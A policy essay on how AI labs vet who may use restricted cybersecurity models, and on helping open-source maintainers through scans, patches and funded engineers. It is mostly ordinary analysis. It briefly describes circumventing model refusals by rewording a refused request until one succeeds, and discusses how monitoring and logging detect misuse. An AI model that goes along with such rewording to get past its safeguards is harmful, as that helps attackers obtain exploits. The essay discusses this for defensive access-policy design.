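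Some open-source developers concluded that projects should know people's real names. The opening post in *Whether to accept contributions from people hiding behind a nickname*, a discussion among GNOME desktop developers, argues that contributors take more care when their own reputation is at stake. Others doubted that identity checks would have stopped an attacker like this one. A reader of the Linux news site LWN suggested such checks in *Verify the identity of developers*, and mss (2024) replied there that a hostile state can issue its operatives with as many genuine documents as they need. Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan, so it's unclear whether a passport check would have worked. It would at least have forced a criminal acting alone to find a convincing false identity.

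### Professionals who turned to crime

Three Americans convicted of extortion had jobs that access programmes treat as a good sign. The Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* describes how Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino, all of whom worked in cybersecurity, attacked several companies in 2023. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment, and got about $1.2 million from one victim. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and were each sentenced to four years in prison.

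Martino's job was to negotiate with ransomware gangs for their victims. He sold his clients' confidential negotiating positions to the gang extorting them, so that it could demand more, and was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July 2026. The Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* adds that Martino's employer hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun. This kind of job should have counted in both men's favour, but it gave Martino access to the victims he betrayed.

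Peter Williams was general manager of a US defence contractor that developed exploits for the American government and selected allies. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million.

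*Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) notes that Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. When his later employer began to suspect a leak, Williams ran the investigation and dismissed a researcher, who later told a reporter that he had been a scapegoat. Labs rely on employers to supervise their staff and to confirm that they have done background checks, but that assurance is worthless if the manager giving it is the one stealing.

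These cases show that people with genuine identities, proven skill and responsible jobs can commit serious crimes. In the invented example, such people would be among the 10 whom the check admits. The cases don't show that security professionals are unusually dishonest. The Justice Department's computer crime section has secured more than 180 convictions since 2020, but its announcements don't include the number of offenders who worked in security, and the figures leave out people who are never caught.

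### Users who never applied

Nobody had vetted the people who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online chat gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

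Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that the report concerned a vendor's environment and that it had found no sign of a breach beyond that environment. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, which is reassuring about these people, but Anthropic had not chosen them.

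Glasswing had only about 50 member organisations then, and Anthropic had chosen them carefully. But David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes him as saying that a leak "was bound to happen". As with the linux-distros list, the risk grows with the number of people with access. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 would pass access to an outsider. The chance of at least one leak would then be about 2% with 25 users and 86% with 2,000. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily this group had got in.

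### Controls after admission

Some dishonest people will pass any check, so a lab also needs to limit what they can do and detect misuse. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better AI than attackers, recommended this combination before the labs launched their programmes. Trusted researchers might have to log in more securely and accept more detailed logging of their activity in exchange for permission to make dual-use requests.

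Logging lets a lab see what users ask for. Anthropic's programme normally requires human review of automatic safety flags, and the company can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar case for customer checks in general, because a provider that knows its users can cut off those who try to get around its safeguards.

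The logs of a competent attacker may look much like those of a competent tester. Jia Tan's eight malicious commits were hidden among normal ones, and an extortionist with a job at a security firm could describe each target as a client. To tell them apart, the lab would have to ask for proof that the target had agreed to the test. Anthropic's default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, so if an exploit turns up in an attack six months after a user wrote it, the original request may be gone unless someone flagged it at the time.

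Open-source projects have drawn a similar lesson from xz and now pay more attention to individual changes. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), one participant said their organisation assumes that any commit could be malicious, and others agreed. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) gives another reason to examine each change, which is that a contributor's identity and reputation are a weaker guide to how a change was made when AI helped to write it. The paper proposes that contributors supply evidence with each change, such as how they tested it and its known limits. Labs can't copy this completely, because a maintainer can read the whole of a proposed change before accepting it, while a lab sees a request and an answer but usually not what the user does next.

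The labs require physical keys and phishing-resistant logins, which protect honest users' accounts from thieves. These would not have stopped Williams, who had legitimate access to what he stole.

Limits on the number of users reduce the chance that one of them is dishonest and make the logs easier to review. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. Every administrator of its Claude Console account, which manages access for the organisation's own programs, counts towards the limit. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its Console workspaces lose the special access until it is back within it. But even the stricter of the two limits, 25 users per organisation, would have allowed about 1,250 people across Glasswing's roughly 50 members. At the hypothetical rate above, the chance of a leak would still have been about 71%.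 A limit on members also would not have covered a contractor working for Anthropic.

With staged access, a new user starts with lower-risk work and gets more access after a period of good use. Anthropic does something similar by giving applicants for a higher tier access to the lower tier while it reviews the rest of their application, but it still bases its decision on the application rather than on their behaviour in the meantime. A lab that counted good use could admit the student with no published findings and let them build a record inside the programme, but a patient attacker could also build one, as Jia Tan did. Staging therefore works best against people who want quick results, and the lab has to keep monitoring users after the last stage.

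OpenAI also limits when reduced refusals apply within an approved account. On its newer models, they stay off until the user turns them on for a request, so ordinary work keeps the usual safeguards.

### Privacy and the labs' answer

Monitoring burdens honest users, who object to more than the loss of anonymity. A security researcher's prompts may contain a client's source code, details of unfixed flaws and working exploits. If a lab keeps those prompts, attackers have a strong reason to try to steal them. Some researchers have also promised their clients not to share such material with anyone, so a data retention rule forces them to break that promise or stay out of the programme.

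In April 2026 Anthropic excluded organisations with a zero data retention agreement, under which it doesn't store their prompts and answers. On its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, it told them to speak to a sales representative. By autumn it let organisations with a retention exemption for its strongest models join for internal work.

Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Anthropic's help page says that eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, but the system was not yet generally available at the start of December. OpenAI handles zero retention separately from admission to Daybreak. Customers with zero retention must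 set up what the company calls Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

These arrangements should satisfy many companies, since a monitor can still stop a dangerous request while the lab keeps no copy. But they weaken later investigations, because if the only record is in the customer's cloud, the lab may need the customer's help to find out what happened. Williams's case shows the danger of relying on that help when the person in charge is the culprit. A lab could reduce that risk by ensuring that no single manager can delete the records.

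Anthropic offers its exemptions and its new system only to organisations, so a freelance researcher with confidential clients has to accept data retention or go without access.

### People who cannot complete the check

The form of the check excludes some honest applicants, regardless of their skill. Anthropic asks that the name on the evidence match the person it is verifying, so ten years of CVE credits under a pseudonym may not help a researcher. The researcher can tell the lab that both names are theirs, but if their government punishes security research, a record of that link is dangerous even if the lab never publishes it. Neither lab lists a bounty platform's vouching as an alternative.

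OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18. A company has good reasons to avoid giving minors a model that refuses fewer requests and to avoid storing their identity documents, even though teenagers find serious flaws and age is an imprecise measure of maturity. Apple's arrangement, in which a teacher takes responsibility for a class, would suit minors better than individual accounts.

Other people lack the right identity documents. Anthropic requires a physical document, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and doesn't accept a photocopy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July that OpenAI's check also includes government ID. A refugee with an expired passport could fail this check, as could someone waiting for new documents after a name change. Letting a known organisation confirm the person's identity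 would help, but it takes more staff time than an automatic check that costs a few dollars.

An applicant's country of residence can matter more than anything they submit. OpenAI accepts individuals only from supported regions. In the exchange about xz, mss objected that limiting key roles to residents of Western countries would discriminate against most of the world's population. Supporters of such rules can reply that a lab has little hope of seeing an offender prosecuted in a country that won't cooperate. This difference in risk is real, but it comes from countries' legal systems, which an honest applicant can't change.

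Governments can also restrict access. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own employees, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported a week later that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost access, while some early testers, including Cisco, could still use the preview version. ENISA lost access even though its identity and defensive role were not in doubt.

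## Deciding which open-source maintainers qualify

A maintainer who passes the identity checks still has to persuade a lab that their project deserves help. The lab wants code that many people depend on, and a maintainer who can confirm a flaw, fix it and release the repaired version. It can't establish either directly from an application form, so it relies on eligibility proxies, measurable signs such as downloads or accepted changes. A maintainer can score well on a proxy without having the quality it is meant to measure.

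### Claude for Open Source

In April, Anthropic referred maintainers to Claude for Open Source, a programme that offers a free subscription. Under the *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*, successful applicants get six months of a plan called Claude Ultra, and Anthropic's normal usage rules still apply. The offer doesn't include reduced refusals, so a maintainer who wants those has to apply separately for Defense Access. The subscription's entry rules are still relevant to security access because they set numerical criteria for which maintainers qualify, and a lab could reuse them.

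According to *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026), the first version, in February, required applicants to be a primary maintainer or core team member of a project with at least 5,000 GitHub stars or 1 million monthly npm downloads. GitHub hosts most open-source projects, and a star is a public bookmark that any user can add. npm is the main download service for JavaScript packages. Applicants also needed permission to merge changes into the project, according to *Anthropic offers free Claude Max access to open source developers* (Gülen, 2026).

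Those thresholds suited popular JavaScript projects but worked badly for old system libraries. *The mismeasure of open source* (Nesbitt, 2026) gives star counts for three such libraries. ICU, a text-handling library in every browser and in Android, has roughly 3,500. c-ares, which looks up internet addresses for curl and other programs, has about 2,100, and the GitHub copy of libxml2 has 735. None of the three would have met the star threshold, and npm downloads don't measure how widely C libraries like these are used.

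Anthropic had widened the criteria by about early July, when vc.ru reported the change in *Anthropic пообещала подарить подписку Claude Max на полгода авторам открытых проектов*. The table compares the old and new criteria. A dependent is another project or package that lists the software as a requirement, and a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code.

| | February 2026 | Current terms |
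|---|---|---|
| Stars | 5,000 | Not used |
| Downloads | 1 million a month from npm | 200,000 a month, added up across an applicant's packages, from any public registry |
| Dependents | Not used | 500 repositories or 100 packages, also added up |
| Role | Core team member with merge access, required | Listed committer or maintainer of a recognised foundation or language project, enough by itself |
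| Changes to other people's projects | Not used | 100 merged pull requests in 12 months |
| Outside contributors to the applicant's project | Not used | 20 with merged pull requests in 12 months |
| OpenSSF criticality score | Not used | 0.4 |
| Recent activity | In the qualifying project, within three months | Any public open-source contribution within 90 days |

Under the current terms, an applicant needs to meet only one of the conditions in the rows between downloads and the criticality score. Every applicant must also meet the rule on recent activity and have a GitHub account in good standing that is at least two years old. Those who miss all the thresholds can apply through a discretionary track by explaining, in up to 500 words, why other software depends on their project.

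Applicants need to meet only one condition, so the rules admit people for different reasons. Having 200,000 monthly downloads is some evidence that a maintainer's code matters, but that maintainer may rarely fix anything. People with 100 merged pull requests can write changes that other projects accept, though they may not maintain anything important themselves. This mixture does little harm when the benefit is a free subscription, which is partly a thank-you. If a lab used the same list to decide whose security requests its models should refuse less often, it would need both kinds of evidence from each person.

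The thresholds also don't measure financial need. FOSS Force (2026) reported in August that Codenotary, a company that sells software supply-chain security, had joined the programme. Only individuals can hold the subscription, but their employer may be able to pay for it. This matters because Anthropic caps the programme at 10,000 people unless it raises the limit.

### Codex for Open Source

OpenAI launched a similar programme, *Codex for Open Source*, in March without publishing any thresholds. It invites applications from core maintainers and people who run widely used projects, and offers six months of ChatGPT Pro with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, along with credits for projects that automate their work. Maintainers whose projects don't fit can explain why the software matters. Willison reports in *Codex for Open Source* (2026) that the form suggested giving stars, monthly downloads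 or another reason for the project's importance, so applicants could guess which numbers might help.

Unlike Anthropic's offer, OpenAI's can include a security product, Codex Security, which scans a project for flaws. OpenAI's offer is separate from Daybreak. Core maintainers with write access, meaning permission to change the code directly, may get Codex Security, and OpenAI reviews their requests case by case. The *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* allow OpenAI to ask for proof that an applicant controls the repository and prohibit recipients from scanning code that they neither own nor have permission to review.

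Proof of control is a useful addition because, unlike download figures, it shows that the applicant can accept a fix. A maintainer could easily provide it, for example by adding a file that OpenAI specifies to the repository. But it only shows authority over one project and gives little indication of how many people depend on that project.

### How the criticality score works

Anthropic's threshold of 0.4 refers to a formula from the Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, an industry group within the Linux Foundation. Securing Critical Projects WG's *Open Source Project Criticality Score (Beta)* describes the result as a measure of a project's influence and importance, from 0 for the least critical to 1 for the most. The formula is:

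C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ [ αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ)) ]

Here C is the score and Sᵢ is the project's value for one signal, such as its number of contributors. Tᵢ is the ceiling above which a higher value adds nothing to the score. The weight αᵢ sets how much the signal counts, and Σ means the sum over all ten signals. The logarithms make early gains count more than later ones, so going from 10 to 100 contributors adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

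The number of contributors has a weight of 2 and a ceiling of 5,000, so a project with 300 contributors gets 2 × log(301) / log(5,001), or about 1.34, from this signal. The number of months since the last update has a weight of −1, so it lowers the score.

The table applies the formula to two invented projects. The first is a popular, year-old command-line tool. The second is a 20-year-old C library that reads a fixed file format. Hundreds of products contain a copy of the library's source code, but this kind of copying, known as vendoring, leaves no record in any registry. The few users who have questions about the library write to a mailing list.

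| Signal | Weight | Ceiling | New tool | Adds | C library | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since creation | 1 | 120 | 12 | 0.53 | 240 | 1.00 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 18 | −0.61 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 300 | 1.34 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Commits per week over the last year | 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
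| Releases in the last year | 0.5 | 26 | 30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 900 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Comments per issue in 90 days | 1 | 15 | 4 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.95 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Total | 8.5 | | | 6.19 | | 2.05 |
| Score (total ÷ 8.5) | | | | **0.73** | | **0.24** |

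The tool passes easily and the library fails, although a flaw in the library could affect far more people. The formula doesn't measure installed copies. The nearest substitute is how often commit messages mention the project, which tends to rise when other projects update to a new version. If a library hasn't changed for 18 months, those projects have no new version to mention.

The library would need almost 370,000 mentions to reach 0.4 through mentions alone. Its maintainer could more easily raise the score to 0.43, without a single new user, through one small commit a week for a year, one release, and five closed GitHub issues with four comments each. Signals based on contributors and activity have a combined weight of 6.5, compared with 2 for mentions.

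Applicants who calculate their own score could get a result that is too low by using the wrong divisor. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* includes an example that divides by 9.5 and gets 0.841, but the weights it lists add up to 8.5, which would give 0.94. OpenSSF's own example, a score of 0.99107 for the server-management system Kubernetes, matches a divisor of 8.5. With the larger divisor, a project that really scores 0.44 would appear to miss Anthropic's threshold. OpenSSF also lets users change the weights, and Anthropic doesn't specify in its terms which settings it uses.

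### Stars for sale

People have a reason to inflate any number that earns a reward. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for stars that looked bought. They looked for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within short periods. They found about six million suspected fake stars, then kept only the 18,617 projects with a suspicious surge in stars.

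Fake-star campaigns peaked in July 2024, when about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars that month showed signs of one. The detection method can't prove that any particular star was bought, but two checks support it. It flagged 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign, and 90% of all the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample.

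Most of these projects appear to have been short-lived traps that offered pirated software or game cheats and delivered malware, not imitations of important infrastructure. Only 229 had links to published packages, and three-quarters of those packages had 1,235 stars or fewer, well below Anthropic's original threshold of 5,000. The study shows that stars are for sale, often in batches of 50 or 100, but with counts this low it doesn't show that fake maintainers were getting free subscriptions. About 70% of the packages had no other package depending on them, despite their stars.

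Anthropic's current criteria are harder to buy your way past, but they can still be gamed. One person could meet the threshold for dependents by publishing 100 tiny packages that all depend on another of their own. Downloads can even rise without any dishonesty, because automated test systems often download a package afresh each time they run. A company running 100 builds a day, each with 67 test jobs, would generate about 200,000 downloads a month. Anthropic reserves the right to ignore trivial or automated activity and to reject people who inflate their figures, which should catch crude attempts if a reviewer checks how the figures were produced.

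### Four awkward applicants

A maintainer with 60 small packages, each downloaded 5,000 times a month, would not have qualified under February's rules because no single project was big enough. Now the downloads are added together, and the total of 300,000 is enough to qualify. This makes sense because an attacker who took over the maintainer's account could reach users of all 60 packages. But adding packages together also rewards maintainers for splitting their work. Nesbitt notes that a Rust project may publish 40 packages where a Python project of the same size publishes one. If those 40 packages depend on each other, they can count as each other's dependents. Counting only dependents that are separate projects run by other people would avoid this.

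Maintainers are harder to assess when their project is hosted away from GitHub. PostgreSQL, SQLite, glibc and FFmpeg all do their main development elsewhere, and OpenSSF's published scores cover only projects on GitHub. Some of these projects keep a GitHub copy, but its contributor list may show whoever updates the copy instead of the people who write the code. Mythos Preview found an old flaw in FFmpeg, so a rule based on GitHub data inconveniences some maintainers whom a security programme should want to include.

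A maintainer who has never used GitHub can't apply to Anthropic's scheme, and one who opens an account today has to wait two years. The two-year rule does block new accounts created just to apply. It would not have stopped Jia Tan for long, since whoever used that name had been contributing to open-source projects for two years by October 2023. A lab could get similar protection by accepting a long history on a project's own server, together with a message signed with the project's release key.

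A third difficulty is that finished software needs little work. A library for a file format that no longer changes may need no commits for years, and unnecessary changes could introduce new flaws. Nesbitt's examples include the typesetting system TeX and the compression program bzip2. In February, Anthropic asked for recent activity in the qualifying project itself, which would have excluded the maintainers of such software in any quarter when the project was inactive. Now any public contribution to open source in the last 90 days is enough, so a maintainer can qualify by reviewing someone else's change.

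The newer rule works better for finished software, but it is weaker evidence that anyone is maintaining it. Commit counts don't prove that either, because automatic updating tools can keep a project looking busy long after its last human maintainer has left, and AI agents can now make regular commits under a person's name. A lab could instead message the project's security contact and see whether someone who can publish a release replies. Whether a project has an active maintainer also matters outside these programmes. Alexander points out that Akrites, a Linux Foundation initiative, will act as "maintainer of last resort" only where a critical package has no active maintainer.

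The fourth applicant belongs to a project's security team. She sorts incoming reports, reproduces the flaws and tests the fixes, but can't merge code. She would not have qualified under Anthropic's February rule, and she doesn't have the write access that OpenAI wants for Codex Security. Under Anthropic's current terms, she could apply through the discretionary track as a significant contributor. She could also qualify with 100 merged pull requests, but people who spend their time checking reports rarely write that many.

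Excluding her would leave one of the project's most useful people without access. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and many related projects, reports that so many findings are arriving that projects are already getting stuck at triage, before anyone starts on a fix. Her colleagues can't lend her an account because both companies forbid sharing. The simplest remedy would be to let a maintainer who controls the project nominate her, and to remove her access if the maintainer withdraws the nomination.

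### Admission through foundations

Foundations can spare a lab from judging thousands of projects itself. The Linux Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes through CNCF, and the Apache Software Foundation both host many open-source projects and know who has authority over each one. Listed maintainers from Apache's project management committees, CNCF, the Linux kernel, CPython and the Rust team can qualify for Anthropic's free subscription without meeting any numerical threshold. Anthropic's list ends with "or similar", so maintainers elsewhere have to guess whether their project counts as recognised.

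Foundations gave maintainers a less direct route to the restricted models. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, and its chief executive, Zemlin (2026), wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that the project was designed to give maintainers these tools free of charge. But CNCF later told its maintainers to approach the model companies themselves and warned that not every project would get access. Working on a partner foundation's project evidently didn't guarantee access. CNCF added that getting started mattered more than which model a project used, because ordinary commercial models were already finding real flaws.

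Much of the labs' support for foundations was money. Anthropic donated $2.5 million to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security work, and $1.5 million to Apache. *Project Glasswing and the ASF* (Rusackas) describes Apache's share as support for infrastructure, security and community operations. In March, seven donors including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already announced $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage (Linux Foundation, 2026). In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software, starting with a few large grants.

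A foundation may use this support better than a lab could. It can hire someone to sort reports for 20 projects, while a free subscription helps one person. It can also vouch for volunteers who lack certificates and security team members who lack commit rights. In the announcement of the March grants, Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project said that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem, but that OpenSSF had the resources to help overworked maintainers process AI-generated reports.

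Admitting maintainers through foundations leaves out projects that no foundation hosts, which can include a small library with one volunteer and no legal entity. Its volunteer could join a foundation, but would probably have to adopt its rules on governance and licensing, which is a lot of work for someone short of time. Foundations also chose their projects for their own reasons, such as shared technology or corporate sponsors, well before membership had any bearing on access to AI models. A lab that admits maintainers mainly through foundations adopts those choices. To include the projects left out, it would need a second route, open to any project that can show that others depend on it.

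### Importance and the capacity to fix

The labs' proxies are mostly better at showing that code matters than at showing that somebody can repair it.

| Proxy | As evidence of importance | As evidence of capacity to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Weak, and open to purchase | Almost none |
| Downloads | Fair within one registry, but they miss copied code | Almost none |
| Dependents | Fair where registries record them | Almost none |
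| Criticality score | Fair for busy GitHub projects, poor for quiet ones | Some, because many active contributors raise it |
| Outside contributors | Some | Mixed, since somebody has to review their changes |
| 100 merged pull requests elsewhere | None for the applicant's own projects | Shows skill, but not authority to release |
| Committer at a recognised foundation | Depends on the project | Good for authority, weak for available time |
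| Record of prompt security fixes | None | Strong |

These ratings are based on what each number counts and on Nesbitt's examples, not on a study that followed projects to see which ones fixed their flaws. Nesbitt, who has supplied data to most of the current scoring efforts, thinks the errors roughly cancel out for modern packages on GitHub. For old C projects the errors add up, because the same project tends to lack download counts, recorded dependents, GitHub activity and visible funding. Scoring systems often record missing figures as zero when they should be "unknown".

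Neither lab lists a record of prompt fixes, the last proxy in the table, as a way to qualify. Openwall's ten-day test for Linux distributions is a version of this proxy. The test would need adjusting for small projects, since a library with no reported flaws has no record of fixes. Its maintainer could show the same ability by publishing a test release.

Importance and capacity have different causes, so a project can have one without the other. A library becomes important when other people copy it into their products, which they can do without paying or telling the maintainer. Capacity depends on how many people work on the project and how much time they have. xz was important but had only one unpaid maintainer, and a 2015 census meant to find neglected infrastructure gave it just six points out of 13 and ranked it 254th. A company's new tool may have ten salaried developers but few users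 who depend on it.

Salaries are also hard to see from outside. According to Nesbitt, the most common way of funding critical open-source software is for a company such as Red Hat or Google to employ the maintainer, but the public files that scoring tools read don't record this. A lab could ask applicants how many hours a week they have for maintenance and who pays for that time.

The time a maintainer has available should affect what the lab offers. Suppose a volunteer has two hours a week, and a serious report takes five hours to confirm and ten to fix, so the work takes seven and a half weeks. If a model cuts the confirmation to one hour, the work will take five and a half weeks. Adding a second maintainer with ten hours a week, and no model, would cut it to less than two weeks if the two can divide the work. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 new CVE records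 by 29 October 2026, more than twice as many as at the same point in 2025, and says that the people who handle them in open-source projects are mostly unpaid volunteers.

It is better for a lab to select projects by importance first, with a person checking the cases where figures are missing, and then ask what each project lacks. Ranking applicants by capacity alone favours projects with paid staff, who can use the model well but may need it least, while ranking by importance alone gives the model to some people who have no time to use it. A maintainer with time and release rights can make good use of a model that refuses fewer requests. One with two hours a week may get more from a colleague's help, or from a tested patch that is ready to review.

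## Giving defenders scans and patches instead of the model

With indirect access, a product or another person prompts the model, and the recipient gets its findings or patches but can't steer it. A maintainer with two hours a week can receive a tested patch this way without a lab approving her to use the model that wrote it. Labs can help more people through indirect access than they are willing to trust with the model itself. It also suits maintainers who would pass the vetting but have no time to use the model.

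### Anthropic's case for sharing only the output

Anthropic explained its reasoning in August, when it began putting Mythos 5 into products for people who couldn't use the model directly. It considers direct access the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm, for instance by rewording a refused request until a version succeeds. In a constrained product, the vendor's software writes the prompts and passes on only one kind of result. Anthropic's example is a repair tool that returns a list of suggested patches, so its users can't ask for an exploit. Anthropic and its partners also check that the model keeps to its task.

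Giving defenders scans and patches instead of the model makes the model harder to misuse, but a patch still shows an attacker where the flaw is. The founders of Akrites, the Linux Foundation initiative for coordinating fixes, warned in *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* that attackers can use AI to find the flaw from a published patch and then build an attack. Someone who scans a library before its maintainers know about the flaw has even longer to build one. Withholding help with exploits also gives less protection now that anyone can download GLM‑5.3, which can write them.

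### Scans, partner products and managed services

Claude Security is Anthropic's scanning product. The customer picks a repository, and Mythos 5 searches it for flaws. Each finding comes with a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix, which a person has to approve. At the August launch, Mythos scans were available only on Claude's Enterprise plan, and an administrator had to turn the product on. Anthropic didn't mention an identity check like the one for Defense Access in its announcement.

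The product is for scanning code the customer owns, but even an honest customer's repository may contain copies of open-source libraries. A scan could then find an unfixed flaw in a volunteer's project, and the customer would be responsible for reporting it.

Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products and services. To use a partner's product, a hospital or water company only has to become the vendor's customer, because Anthropic deals with the vendor. In a managed service, a security firm's staff do the work and give the client the results. A firm needs separate approval to use Anthropic's verification programme for client work, so a client depends on its supplier qualifying.

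If a client doubts a finding, staff at a managed service can ask the model about it, but a product may not let the client enter a question.

Volunteer maintainers may now find it easier to get the model than the scan. Since October, maintainers on any paid plan have been able to apply for Defense Access, which lets them use a Mythos model directly. The scan requires an Enterprise plan, which makes little sense for someone who maintains one library in the evenings.

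### What a maintainer loses without questions

Suppose a scan of the hypothetical image library reports that a negative height makes the library write outside its memory, and rates the flaw critical. The maintainer thinks an earlier function already rejects negative heights. If she could prompt the model, she would ask it to check that function. She might then ask whether the same mistake appears elsewhere, or whether the suggested patch would stop the library from opening old files. With only a finding and a patch, she has to check all this herself or accept a change she may not need.

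Claude Security partly solves this by letting users open a finding in Claude Code and work on the fix there. But they do so with the models their organisation already has, not with Mythos, so follow-up questions go to a model that didn't find the flaw and may have stricter safeguards, like those that stopped the engineer in the November case after a single fix.

Context from the maintainer greatly improves the quality of findings. Trail of Bits, a security firm that ran a large bug-finding effort with OpenAI's models, reported in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance. Security documentation from PyCA, the group behind a widely used Python cryptography library, dramatically reduced false positives. The firm advises projects to write down their threat model (which attacks matter and which inputs the software can trust) and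 to direct AI tools to it with a file called AGENTS.md. A maintainer can do this once, without access to any restricted model, and help every researcher whose tools read the file.

### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June 2026 as part of Daybreak. Trail of Bits' engineers use the restricted models, and maintainers work with the engineers. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), each project starts with a conversation about what the maintainer needs, such as checking reported flaws, writing patches or improving automated tests. The engineers then reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess its severity. They review every security issue by hand before the maintainer sees it. HackerOne and the security firm Calif help with triage and disclosure.

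Maintainers apply through a short form. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* invites anyone who maintains "something the world depends on" and sets no minimum number of stars or downloads. Neither company explains in these announcements which of them chooses the participants or how it ranks applicants. The first participants included well-known projects such as curl, Python and Go, and the programme had a growing waiting list after one week.

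A selected project gets an engineer's full attention for a week, along with patches and better security tools. Its maintainers also get six months of ChatGPT Pro and may get Codex Security, so they can do some work themselves after the engineer leaves. They decide which patches to accept and how to disclose flaws.

When the reports are good, maintainers can fix flaws quickly without having used the model. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. At python.org, the engineers left an automatic check on future changes to the site's build process.

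The maintainers quoted by Trail of Bits are enthusiastic. One found the reports better than every other report the project had received that year, and others praised the working demonstrations and realistic severity ratings. But the firm chose these comments for a page advertising the scheme, so they are weak evidence about the average project. One maintainer also expected to need a while to get through all the findings. An engineer who stays for a week can leave a volunteer with months of work, and Trail of Bits' own running count shows that projects had merged fixes for less than a quarter of the issues reported.

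### The Defender Advantage Fund and resident engineers

Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund helps maintainers less directly. It gives organisations Claude credits for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that others can copy, or making projects resistant to whole classes of attack. A lone maintainer benefits only if one of those organisations picks her project.

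Credits cover the use of a model but not the engineers needed to work with it. Trail of Bits found that the work that takes the most effort now comes after discovery, which Anthropic had also identified as the bottleneck. A model can help with that work, but an organisation with no spare staff could spend its credits and mostly produce more reports. The fund is better suited to groups that already employ people to check the results.

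*SEIRs*, from the open-source security fund Alpha-Omega, describes a scheme called Security Engineers in Residence, which began in May 2026. A body that supports a group of related projects, such as the Ruby or PHP community, uses a grant from Alpha-Omega to contract an engineer. The engineer validates findings before passing them on, helps write fixes and takes over some of the work when reports surge. Volunteers in those communities can get this help free, but projects outside them have no resident engineer to ask.

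### Akrites

Even when one company supplies a good patch, others may still report the same flaw. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites on 25 June to coordinate such reports in one place, where a shared security incident response team handles them. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase.

Akrites invites organisations that contribute engineers or money to open-source security. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reported that each member must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on its membership tier. An unpaid maintainer can't meet those terms alone. She takes part mainly by receiving reports and reviewing patches, which doesn't require membership. A foundation that joins can also represent its volunteers, as the Rust Foundation, a founding member, could do for Rust's.

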